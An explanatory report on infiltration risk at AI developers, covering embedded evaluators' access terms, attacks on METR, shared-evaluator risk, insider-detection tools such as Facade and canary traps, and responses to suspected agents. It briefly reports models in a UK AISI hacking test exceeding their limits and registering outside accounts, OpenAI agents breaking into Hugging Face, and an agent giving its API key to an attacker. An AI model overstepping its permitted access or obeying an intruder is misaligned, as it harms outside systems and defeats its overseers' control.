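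METR is at the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing for evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio started at the lowest level, and Anthropic said it would consider giving it more access after the current review. Starting a new evaluator with limited access is sensible, but good conduct at the lowest level is only weak evidence of loyalty, just as the safe border crossings were in Operation Trust. An evaluator that hopes to move up also has a reason not to annoy the company.

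OpenAI announced its first four embedded evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team that will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter review of OpenAI's own tests. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length, including those for METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

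| Engagement | Within reach | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's risk assessment teams have | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to and can withhold information on security grounds |
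| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | Selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and their results | Nothing published about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | That run only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics said this was far less access than an employee has. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

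The security case for withholding Slack from evaluators is stronger than the critics acknowledge. Staff messages can contain secrets from every project, and the hacker who broke into OpenAI in 2023 stole details of its technology from employees' discussions. But Von Arx is right that staff messages also show what employees tell each other when no evaluator is listening. A developer could give the evaluator access to the channels that concern the system under review, or let the evaluator choose search terms and watch an employee run the search.

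The restriction on conversations is harder to defend. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. These rules help OpenAI protect its secrets, but they prevent an employee from raising a concern privately. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A developer could instead tell all its employees which topics are off limits and let them discuss everything else with the evaluators in confidence.

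Some controls suit embedded staff well. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off" periods. According to Reuters, the companies and evaluators also discussed having employees observe embedded teams, and barring evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. An observer makes sense when someone handles model weights, but would discourage frank answers in an interview. The ban on working at two developers at once is reasonable for individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

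### Evaluators as targets

Attackers have already tried to reach developers' models through an evaluator. METR (2026) describes two incidents on its own systems. In one, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal server in March 2026, and a software flaw silently turned off the server's login requirement. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, the code a program uses to identify itself to a model's owner, and the agent supplied it. The attacker then used about $600,000 worth of AI services over three weeks.

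The stolen key gave access only to public models. METR was slow to notice the theft partly because its evaluations often use a lot of computing power and produce many error messages. The developer had also provided the service free, so METR received no bill. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, $600,000 would buy 60 billion tokens. If the key had given access to an unreleased model, a rival could have collected a huge set of its answers to train on. A fixed spending limit for each evaluation would have stopped the misuse much earlier, and METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

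In May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may also have wanted access to frontier models. They tried stolen passwords, scanned new services for weaknesses and sent deceptive messages to staff. During the same period, METR had mistakenly exposed a way to query a database of unpublished test results, which also contained some sensitive model data that should not have been there. METR took the service offline when it first responded to the attack, then restored it without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher later found the flaw and reported it.

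METR found no evidence that the attackers obtained sensitive information, and an outside security firm checked its findings on the March incident. Nothing links either incident to a state. But attackers at OC4 or OC5 would be more patient than these, and a small non-profit that tests models for four of the largest developers is an obvious target. METR hired a security lead afterwards, which suggests that it had too few security staff for the access it held.

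METR also has precautions that other evaluators could copy. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", for every non-public model. Only the researchers evaluating a model can use it or see its answers, and they keep a separate copy of the analysis code. New staff undergo background and reference checks and practise deflecting awkward questions. For example, they learn not to say that METR *lacks* access to a particular model, because a listener who hears enough denials can work out which models it can access.

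These precautions contributed to METR's certification under SOC 2 Type I, a common security audit. A Type I audit checks whether an organisation's controls are suitably designed on a given date, not whether they work over the following months. Under RAND's rule for suppliers at SL3, an evaluator with sensitive access should be as secure as the developer, which few small organisations can manage alone. The company laptops and offices that Anthropic gave METR help because the most sensitive material can stay on Anthropic's systems.

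### One evaluator, several developers

Like METR, the security company Irregular has several large clients. Willison (2026) notes that Irregular ran a test for Google in May 2026 and was also involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. These were misconfigured tests in which models reached real systems, not infiltration, but they show that one mistake or one hostile insider at a shared evaluator can affect four competitors.

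A hypothetical example illustrates when it is dangerous for developers to share an evaluator. Suppose there are four developers, each evaluator has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, and a compromised evaluator exposes all its clients.

| Arrangement | Chance that any developer is exposed | Average number exposed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer has its own evaluator | 7.8% | 0.08 |
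| All four share one evaluator | 2% | 0.08 |
| All four use the same four evaluators | 7.8% | 0.31 |

Sharing a single evaluator makes a compromise rarer but much more damaging. If the developers all share the same four evaluators, a compromise is more likely than with one and still severe, because attackers have more organisations to target and can reach every developer through any of them. However, four evaluators can find more problems than one can, and they can check each other's results. If the developers give each evaluator a different quarter of the sensitive material, the average loss falls by about three-quarters, roughly to what it would be with one evaluator.

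The narrow tasks that OpenAI gave its four evaluators may have a similar effect, although critics have good reason to ask who can see all the findings together. A small team with wider access could work on the developer's premises to combine them. Separate teams inside each evaluator also help, but give little protection if one administrator can open every team's files.

Concentrating the work in fewer evaluators also has a benefit, because a large evaluator can afford full-time security staff, while ten small ones probably can't. Spreading the work across more organisations is therefore safer only if each one meets a minimum security standard or they all work on equipment that the developer secures.

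### Government institutes and private evaluators

Governments have their own evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These evaluators don't depend on developers for money. They can also put staff through security clearance and draw on secret knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers, while a private evaluator usually can't do either.

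OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and later found two new security flaws in it. CAISI combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents and got past the product's protections about half the time. An attacker could have used the flaws to control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites.

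A government institute can still make mistakes when it tests a model. In July 2026, UK AISI switched off some safeguards and gave models internet access for a hacking test, and some of the models went beyond the test's limits. OpenAI (2026) reports that two of the 19 incidents involved its own model, which had registered accounts with outside services. UK AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with outside testers on isolation, handling of login credentials, monitoring and rules for stopping a test.

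Clearance has the limits described earlier, since Boyce, Snowden and Hanssen were all cleared. A developer that accepts a government's assurance about an evaluator may know as little about the person as Groves knew about Fuchs. Government institutes also have interests of their own. The state that runs the institute may want to buy the model, use it for espionage or promote the company that makes it, and it may keep an embarrassing finding secret.

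Dividing the work therefore makes sense. Cleared government staff are best suited to run tests that need secret knowledge, such as tests of whether a model could help build a biological weapon. Private evaluators are better suited to check whether the developer keeps its promises, provided they can publish what they find.

### Who decides which evaluators to trust

Developers have real secrets to protect. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. It also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. But a developer can cite the same risks to avoid a critic, and it may not need to give a reason, because the evaluations are voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, describes outside assessments as something developers may arrange at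 the times and depths likely to give useful results.

Depending on developers for access can influence what evaluators write. In July 2026, during a hacking test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that, while drafting and redacting their account, they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

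Employees may also become reluctant to help. Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes one of them, Mikita Balesni, who wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

Evaluators have reason to underrate the risk of infiltration through their own ranks, because their work depends on wide access and they tend to see restrictions as obstacles. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers signed a public letter demanding broad access, control over findings and protection from retaliation. These demands are reasonable, but broad access also makes an evaluator more valuable to a hostile intelligence service. The March theft from METR began with something one researcher did for convenience,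 although METR kept that person away from anything sensitive.

Developers may also have to choose between a more secure evaluator and a more independent one. Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture can presumably afford much better security than a small non-profit. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess.

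Vetting by a third party would make it harder for a developer to exclude someone for their opinions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams. A separate body could check each person's identity, history and conflicts of interest, then tell the developer what it had checked and any limits it recommended. The developer could still object, but only with a specific reason. The vetting body would need a fixed fee and regular audits, since USIS, a background-check contractor, allegedly skipped its reviews to meet revenue targets. It would also hold a list of everyone with deep access to several developers, which a hostile intelligence service would want to steal.

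Published criteria would help to reveal when a developer is using security as a pretext for refusing evaluators. A developer could state which devices, checks and ownership rules it requires for each form of access, then disclose each year how many evaluators it refused and how many of those had met the criteria. If it turned away a critic who met them all, it would have to explain why. A hostile intelligence service would learn from the criteria what to prepare for, so the developer should keep the details of its checks private.

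An appeal has to be quick to be useful. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and a dispute that took a month would use up most of it. The evaluator could start with narrower access while a reviewer allowed to see the confidential evidence decides the appeal. Sometimes that evidence will come from an intelligence agency, and the person it concerns may never learn what it is. The appeal is then less fair, but still better than leaving the decision to the company under review.

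A secured computing environment that lets an evaluator run any test on the weights without being able to copy them gives the developer less reason to refuse a critic. The environment also has to protect the evaluator, by hiding its test questions from the developer and proving that the evaluator tested the right model. For example, the system can calculate a *cryptographic hash* of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them, and the developer can later show that the released model has the same hash. Secured environments work well for measuring what a model can do, but they do not replace interviews or internal records, and they cannot prevent an evaluator from remembering an algorithmic insight.

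Laws can settle some of these questions by making audits compulsory, as Illinois's SB 315 does. Mitch and colleagues compare several ways to regulate the security of AI developers. In the strictest, a government agency inspects developers and simulates attacks on them, and the law protects whistleblowers. In two lighter versions, private assessors audit developers regularly. Mitch and colleagues expect the strict version to achieve the highest security and impose the greatest burden on companies.

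Requiring developers to have an audit does little to ensure independence if they can choose and pay a lenient auditor. If the law instead requires developers to admit any qualified auditor, a front company that qualifies would also get in. Whoever approves auditors would therefore have to vet each auditor's owners, funders and other clients as carefully as a developer should vet its own suppliers.

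## Detecting a penetration

Some hostile outsiders will get valid access despite screening and access limits, so a developer also needs ways to detect them. Fuchs, Philby and Azef worked among colleagues for years before information from elsewhere exposed them. A modern developer has far better records than those colleagues had, but the records show only what an account did, and a spy often does the same things as an honest contractor.

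### Access logs and behaviour analytics

An access log records which account opened which file or system, when, and from which device. Most other technical checks depend on these logs, so an intruder has good reason to alter them. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want the most important logs kept on media that nobody can overwrite. The developer also has to get logs from suppliers that work on their own servers, or it will see nothing until the finished data arrive.

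*Behaviour analytics* is software that learns a baseline of normal activity for each user and alerts an analyst when activity departs sharply from that baseline. Suppose an agency engineer usually opens about 40 files a day, all related to one tool. If her account opens 3,000 files one night, including designs for an unreleased model, the software should raise an alert. Behaviour analytics detects stolen logins well because a thief rarely knows the owner's habits.

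Baselines are less reliable for outsiders than for permanent staff. A contractor on a six-month project has little history, and what is normal for her changes with each new task. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI in cybersecurity, notes that analysts have to keep adjusting baselines by hand as people's work changes. If a placed agent has been spying since his first day, his baseline includes the spying. Heavy legitimate use can also hide a theft, as it did when an attacker used METR's stolen API key.

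Google has used a more refined system since 2018 on employees, temporary workers, vendors and contractors. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) explains that the system scores each access by how unusual it is for that person. One neural network turns facts about the person, such as their role, projects and meetings, into a list of numbers. Another does the same for the document or database, based on who has opened it before. Training brings the two lists close together for normal accesses and pushes them apart for artificial mismatches. A large distance between the lists marks an access as suspicious, so opening a single file can trigger an alert if nobody near the person works on anything like it.

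Facade discards an alert when several people with similar colleagues open similar files at about the same time, because they probably share a business reason. Kantchelian and colleagues consider this safe if compromising several people is much harder than compromising one. That assumption fails when a hostile service controls a supplier with hundreds of workers on the same project. A developer that uses such a filter should count everyone from one supplier as a single person.

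### Transfers between compartments

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want developers at ISL3 and above to log everything that crosses a compartment boundary and keep the logs in one place. Repeated copying from several compartments to a single destination should trigger an alert. *Data-loss prevention* software checks emails, uploads and other outgoing transfers for sensitive material, and can block a transfer. At ISL4 the operating system also labels every copy of a sensitive file, so that the controls cover the copies too.

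Transfer monitoring works best against thefts of large files, such as model weights. A note explaining a training method would fit in an ordinary email, and an outsider could also photograph it on the screen or remember it.

A patient agent can avoid an alert by copying files slowly. If the software flags anyone who copies 500 files a day, someone who copies 50 a day can take 12,500 in a year of 250 working days. The developer should therefore also add up transfers over several months and across all the workers from each supplier.

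### Mismatches in identity and location

Impostors often give themselves away after they are hired. The July 2026 alert on North Korean workers, which the FBI also published, lists several signs that online job platforms can check:

- several accounts that connect from the same internet address
- one account that connects from several addresses within a short time
- sessions that stay open unusually long, or implausibly high working hours
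- frequent changes to contact or bank details
- a payment account in somebody else's name

Developers and staffing agencies can look for the same signs. Many of these signs have innocent explanations. For example, all the staff in an agency's office may share one internet address, and a traveller's address changes with every hotel.

A laptop farm defeats a simple location check because the laptop is where it should be. The developer can still look for remote-control software on the device, but usually can't see that the same house contains laptops from other employers. Some of the companies deceived by Christina Chapman's scheme could have noticed the shared address if they had compared records.

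These checks do nothing against a recruited worker who uses his own name and works from his own home.

### Colleagues and outside tips

Colleagues sometimes notice signs that logs don't record, such as repeated questions about other people's projects or sudden unexplained wealth. In 1996, a colleague of Ana Montes, an American analyst who spied for Cuba, reported her to a security officer on little more than instinct. The officer interviewed her, found nothing he could act on and filed the report. Four years later, he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington, and he remembered her. The earlier report helped the FBI identify Montes, whom it arrested in 2001.

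Suspicion among colleagues can also point to the wrong person. *HBEE* (2026), a study that simulated an office with AI agents, found that an adaptive hostile agent can make a system that relies on peers' suspicions flag mostly innocent people. Simulated agents are poor evidence about human offices, but hostile services do cast suspicion on innocent people, as Giskes did with the two agents who escaped during the Englandspiel.

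Remote contractors have few colleagues who could notice suspicious behaviour, and their agency may not want to report a problem if it could lose a customer by doing so. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compulsory holidays and job rotation at ISL4, so that somebody else occasionally does each sensitive job. A developer could require the same of its agencies. A replacement might find a hidden program or an unexplained arrangement with another team, but would find nothing if the infiltrator had only been memorising what he read.

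Defectors, governments and other companies can reveal a penetration that no internal check would find, but such tips are rare and may arrive years late or contain only a codename. A hostile intelligence service can also send a false defector to discredit a loyal worker, and a government may withhold what it knows to protect its source.

A developer can prepare for tips by naming someone to receive them and keeping access logs long enough to check what a tip alleges. The document that led the FBI to Klaus Fuchs was five years old when the bureau received it. A developer that deletes its logs after 90 days could not find out who had opened a document the previous year.

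### Canary traps

A *canary trap* gives each recipient a slightly different version of a document, so that a leaked copy points to its source. Suppose a developer wants to send a memo to 5,000 outsiders. The author finds 13 places where either of two wordings would do, such as "begin" or "start". The number of possible versions is

2¹³ = 8,192

so every recipient can have a different one. Twelve choices would give only 4,096. If a copy turns up on a rival's server, the developer reads off the 13 choices and looks up who received that combination.

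A canary trap fails if the developer never sees a leaked copy of the memo. If a hostile intelligence service studies the memo in private, the developer has nothing to compare unless a defector or a friendly government supplies a copy with the exact wording. Canary traps are therefore much better at finding people who leak to the press than people who spy for a state.

Paraphrasing can remove most of the marks that identify a recipient's copy. If only three of the 13 choices survive in a summary, they narrow the list of suspects from 5,000 people to about 625. Light editing is more dangerous because it can incriminate someone else. Because 5,000 of the 8,192 possible versions are in use, changing one choice produces another recipient's version about 61% of the time. With 30 choices, there would be more than a billion possible versions, and an accidental change would almost never produce another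 recipient's version.

The developer can also vary a document's content instead of its wording. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest slightly altered training recipes or settings, which are more likely to survive a paraphrase. The changes must be harmless, or they will mislead the honest people who use the document.

Two agents who pool their copies can see where the versions differ, which would be at about six or seven of the 13 places. By mixing the choices there, they can create a third person's version. They cannot see the marks their copies share, and these would still narrow the list to roughly 40 to 80 people. Mathematicians have designed codes that can identify at least one member of a small group that pools its copies, but these codes need many more marks.

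Even a perfect match identifies only the account that received the copy. Someone else may have stolen the login or photographed the recipient's screen. Before treating the recipient as a suspect, the developer should check which device opened the document and from where, and whether the recipient was working at the time.

### The agent who takes only what the job allows

The hardest person to detect is an outsider who never exceeds the limits of the job. An engineer who repairs a data-processing tool has to read its code every day. If she also memorises parts of it for a hostile service, her access log looks the same as an honest engineer's. Montes worked this way, memorising documents at the office and typing them up at home.

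Google's detection system, Facade, has the same weakness. Kantchelian and colleagues assume that a hostile or stolen account behaves unusually for someone with that role and access. Google had been using Facade for about four years when Linwei Ding began copying its trade secrets in 2022. Google has not said publicly whether Facade flagged him.

The table gives a rough judgement of how likely each method is to produce a warning, based on how the methods work. Nobody has measured these rates for real spies.

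| Source of warning | Stolen login | Impostor | Recruited outsider who exceeds the job | Recruited outsider who stays within it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour analytics | Good | Limited | Good | Poor |
| Transfer monitoring | Good for large thefts | Good for large thefts | Good for large thefts | Poor |
| Identity and location checks | Good | Good | None | None |
| Colleagues | Poor | Limited | Limited | Limited |
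| Canary trap | May point to the account's owner | Good if a copy surfaces | Good if a copy surfaces | Good if a copy surfaces |
| Outside tips | Rare | Rare | Rare | Rare |

A hostile service usually wants more than its agent's job gives access to. Martin and Mercer note that insiders typically acquire access beyond what their role gives them. Compartments therefore help detect an agent as well as limit the damage, because an agent with a narrow job has to step outside it sooner. A developer can also plant decoy files that nobody needs for their work, so that any attempt to open one is worth investigating.

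Access records are also weak evidence about sabotage. A data contractor who writes poisoned training examples opens no unusual files and transfers only the work he was hired to produce. The developer has to look for the poisoning in the examples and in the behaviour of the trained model.

### Tests on invented data

Companies rarely release logs of their workers, so most researchers test detection software on synthetic data. The best-known collection, the CERT insider-threat data, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and the company ExactData. It simulates 500 days of logins, emails, web visits and file activity at a large organisation, with a few malicious users added.

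*The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) lists five kinds of malicious user in a recent version of the CERT dataset. One works after hours and uploads data to WikiLeaks. Another looks for jobs with competitors and copies files to a thumb drive. A third is an administrator who steals a supervisor's password. A fourth searches another machine and emails files home for three months, and the fifth, affected by layoffs, uploads documents to Dropbox. All five do something conspicuous, unlike a patient spy who reads only the files needed for the job.

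Glasser and Lindauer (2013), who created the data, warn in *Bridging the Gap* that they had no comparable real data and chose most of the settings ad hoc. Researchers can use the data to confirm that a program finds the heaviest users of USB drives, but not to show that such people are more likely to be malicious. Real logs also turned out to be much messier. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) adds that the data contain no Slack conversations or records of code changes, and no examples of an attacker who manipulates people or gathers files in stages.

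The share of malicious users also affects what proportion of the users a program flags are malicious. Jurišić and Tomičić reviewed 131 studies and found that nearly half used version 4.2, in which 70 of 1,000 users are malicious. Fewer than a quarter used version 6.2, in which 5 of 4,000 are. Suppose a program catches 80% of malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. About 86% of the users it flags on version 4.2 would be malicious, compared with about 9% on version 6.2.

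Accuracy can be a misleading measure of detection when threats are rare. For *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), Gelman, Hastings and Kenley created computer logs in which 1% of the messages indicated a threat. A program that flagged none of them would be 99% accurate. Many researchers instead use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of threats caught.

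A detection method with a high F1 score on one dataset may score lower on another. *Chimera* (2025) simulates a company with AI agents to produce more varied logs. According to its project page, *Dataset and Source Code*, existing detection methods averaged an F1 score of 0.99 on the CERT data but 0.83 on the new logs. Both datasets are simulated, so neither score shows how well the methods would find a real spy.

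Confusion about the data can make results look stronger than they are. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) wrongly describes version 4.2 as data from a real enterprise. Its method reduced false alarms on those data from about 80 a day to about six. At that lower rate, a developer with 5,000 outsiders would still have about 32 false alarms a day.

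### Results from real organisations

A more realistic test adds invented attacks to real records. Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues did this in 2014 in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, and Google tested Facade in a similar way. Kantchelian and colleagues report that Facade detected simulated attackers while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.01% of users a day. For single suspicious accesses, the false-alarm rate was as low as three in a million (0.0003%). By comparison, *ADSAGE* (2020) cites an earlier method that caught 86% of threats in the CERT data but would raise 200,000 false alarms per million records.

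Google needs such low rates because of its size. Among 100,000 workers, a daily false-alarm rate of 0.01% produces ten false alarms a day, which would use up all the daily investigations that Kantchelian and colleagues allowed for. They acknowledge that keeping false alarms this low means missing more attacks. They write that Facade uncovered several unsuspected malicious events within weeks of its introduction, but do not say that any involved a foreign spy.

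Field results from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern analysts' workload or ordinary intrusions. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *RedChronos* that their AI system reduced manual review of security logs by about 90% at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. This result doesn't show how many malicious insiders the system missed.

*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) evaluates an AI agent that searches for attacks on Microsoft's customers. Customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged about 80% correct. The share was lowest, about 73%, for alerts about an intruder first getting in, because early signs of an intrusion can resemble unusual but harmless logins. The figures come from Microsoft, which sells the product, and cover only the alerts that customers chose to grade. They also concern intrusions in general, so they do not show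 how well the agent would detect a contractor who misuses valid access.

No public study appears to show what share of real state agents any detection system catches. A developer can test its own system by having trusted staff stage thefts, including some that stay within the limits of a contractor's job. Twenty trials would give only a rough estimate. If the system caught 16 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Jurišić and Tomičić point out that researchers rarely report how long detection takes or how many alerts an analyst must review to find one insider. A developer should measure both before relying on a product.

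### Combining signals

A single alert is usually weak evidence because of the base rate, as in the polygraph example. Suppose there are five agents among 5,000 outsiders, and an alert catches 80% of agents but wrongly flags 1% of innocent people. It will flag four agents and about 50 innocent people, so the probability that a flagged person is an agent is

4 / (4 + 50) ≈ 7%

Now suppose that a second, independent sign is 20 times as likely in an agent as in an innocent person. It multiplies the odds by 20:

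(4 / 50) × 20 = 1.6

Odds of 1.6 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 62%. If the sign appeared in 60% of agents and 3% of innocent people, for example, an average of 2.4 agents and 1.5 innocent people among the 54 flagged would show it.

The calculation is valid only if the two signs have separate causes. Suppose a login from a new country triggers the alert, and the second sign is work at unusual hours. An honest contractor on a business trip may well show both. If 40 of the 50 innocent people were flagged because they were travelling, and 60% of travellers work at unusual hours, about 24 innocent people would show both signs instead of 1.5.

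| Group | Agents | Innocent people | Share who are agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outsiders | 5 | 4,995 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the alert | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| Flagged, with an independent second sign | 2.4 | 1.5 | 62% |
| Flagged, with a second sign that travel also causes | 2.4 | 24.3 | 9% |

Before combining signs, the analyst should look for an ordinary explanation, for example by checking whether a travel booking accounts for odd working hours. Confirmed travel does not clear the person, because hostile intelligence services often prefer to meet their agents abroad. Illness, a new project or a software fault can also cause several signs at once. A colleague's report counts as separate evidence only if the colleague did not know about the alert.

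As with a second polygraph test, requiring two signs also means missing more agents, in this example more than half of the five. Requiring both is reasonable before a serious step such as suspending someone, but a single strong sign can still justify a quiet check.

The 1% error rate also needs a time period. If the alert wrongly flags 1% of innocent people every day, it produces about 50 false alarms a day among 5,000 outsiders. If these errors are random, about 92% of innocent people will be flagged at least once in 250 working days. At Facade's rate of 0.01% a day, about 2.5% would be.

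### Privacy, trust and the law

The most thorough monitoring is the most intrusive. For ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose monitoring staff who handle critical insights by combining data on building entry, travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings and the content of communications. Such data can reveal a person's health, family problems or contact with a union. *HBEE* warns that illness, family circumstances, a change of role or neurodivergence could produce patterns that a system treats as suspicious. It recommends using alerts only to decide where people should investigate, not to punish anyone automatically.

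Monitoring, like questions about foreign ties, can make people less willing to report an approach. Workers may also fear that the developer will use its logs to find whistleblowers. To reduce this risk, the developer can require a stated reason for every search of a named person's records, and have someone outside the security team review the searches. It can keep basic access records for years to check old tips, but delete message contents much sooner.

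The law often limits how a developer can monitor even its own systems. American federal law generally allows a company to do so, especially if users have consented, but some states add requirements, such as New York's rule that employers give written notice of electronic monitoring. In the European Union, monitoring has to be necessary and proportionate, and workers' consent is seldom enough to justify it because they may not feel free to refuse. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his private messages, partly because the national courts had not established whether he had been warned in advance.

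When an agency employs the workers, it and the developer have to agree who tells them about the monitoring, who may see the results and who answers complaints. In the United States, close control over an agency's workers can help make the developer their joint employer, with legal duties towards them. Monitoring a supplier's own computers could expose the secrets of its other customers, which may be the developer's competitors, as they were at Mercor. A managed laptop used only for the developer's work avoids much of this problem. The developer has no similar claim to search a contractor's personal phone. It also needs local legal advice before monitoring workers abroad.

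A monitoring system can itself become a target. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2026), a report on nuclear facilities, warns that AI monitoring gives attackers more to attack and that people may misuse it. Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's case records for signs that it suspected him. Only people on a separate short list should therefore have access to alerts, and a security firm hired to review the alerts needs the same checks as any other outsider with deep access.

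## Acting on a suspicion

Even good evidence of a penetration usually leaves room for doubt. In the earlier example of two independent warning signs, more than a third of the people who showed both were innocent. A developer therefore has to act before it knows whether the suspect is an agent, a careless worker or someone whose login was stolen. The order of the first steps matters, because some of them can destroy evidence or warn the suspect.

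### Preserve the evidence

The developer should first copy the evidence to a place the suspect cannot reach. It needs the suspect's access logs and messages, the contents of their managed laptop, and the record of who approved their access. If the suspect is a data contractor, it also needs every training example they submitted. The security team should stop any automatic deletion and note who handles each copy.

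Only the few people with access to alerts should know about the inquiry, and they should not discuss it on systems that the suspect or the suspect's administrators can read. In the spring of 1999, Hanssen discovered the FBI's hunt for a Russian spy by searching the bureau's case records. He was the spy, but the bureau suspected a CIA officer. *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2003) found that he learned the officer's name within a day. He then warned Moscow about the investigation.

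### Cut access or keep watching

Cutting access stops further losses immediately. It is the right choice when another hour of access could do great harm, for example if the suspect can copy model weights or change training data. The developer should close every account, key, device and door pass at the same moment, since some North Korean workers have published stolen code or demanded money after their employers discovered them. But a sudden cut also warns anyone who works with the suspect, and they may delete files, stop for a few months or leave.

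If the developer leaves a suspect's access open and watches, it may learn who else is involved and how the material gets out. The FBI did this with Hanssen after it identified him in late 2000. It gave him a senior post at headquarters, where it could monitor him more easily. He started on 13 January 2001, and on 12 February the bureau found $50,000 that the Russians had left for him. It arrested him six days later, after he had left them a package. But the FBI already had strong evidence against Hanssen and needed proof for a court. Watching is less productive when the suspicion is vague. MI5 found nothing incriminating when it watched Fuchs, even though decrypted messages had implicated him.

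Invented figures show how much watching can cost. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a contractor is an agent. If he is, there is a 30% chance that he has accomplices, and a month of watching would reveal them half the time. The chance that the month exposes accomplices is

0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 9%

Watching a suspect has a 60% chance of giving an agent another month inside the developer. It is worthwhile only if the developer values finding the agent's accomplices nearly seven times as much as preventing the theft and damage possible in that month.

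The developer can improve these odds by reducing what the suspect can take. It might move the whole team to a less sensitive task for an ordinary business reason, so that no one is singled out. It should set an end date and decide in advance which actions will lead it to cut off access immediately. Only the authorities should follow someone outside work or stage a false approach.

### Bring in counsel and the authorities

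Welling and colleagues recommend that lawyers direct the investigation and that the company record the facts behind each step. Otherwise the company may face claims of discrimination, retaliation, defamation or unpaid wages. As in screening, it should rely on objective signs and treat everyone in a similar role alike.

When a state may be involved, it makes sense to contact an intelligence or police service early, because it can search homes, follow money abroad and compare the case with others it knows about, which a company can't do. However, investigators may ask the developer to leave access open longer than it wants, or to delay warning a partner. The developer should agree with them beforehand on who can order access to be cut off, and keep that power itself wherever model weights are at risk.

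Lawyers also have to act quickly if the outsider may be North Korean. US sanctions generally prohibit paying such a worker, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can penalise a company even if it did not know whom it was paying. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the company may also be liable under export controls. Fisch and colleagues reported in 2026 that neither OFAC nor the Justice Department had brought a case against a deceived employer, and that officials had described such companies as victims. They also warned that a company with a poor compliance programme could still face criminal charges.

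The next payment is the most urgent problem. State law may require the developer to pay final wages promptly, while sanctions law may forbid any payment. Welling and colleagues suggest taking legal advice before paying anything and considering whether to block the money or hold it in escrow. They also warn that a worker may present an extortion demand as a request for severance. If an agency pays the worker, the developer should ask it to hold the payment too, and not assume that the agency bears all the liability. Lawyers can then advise on whether to report the payments to OFAC voluntarily.

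### When the suspect works for another firm

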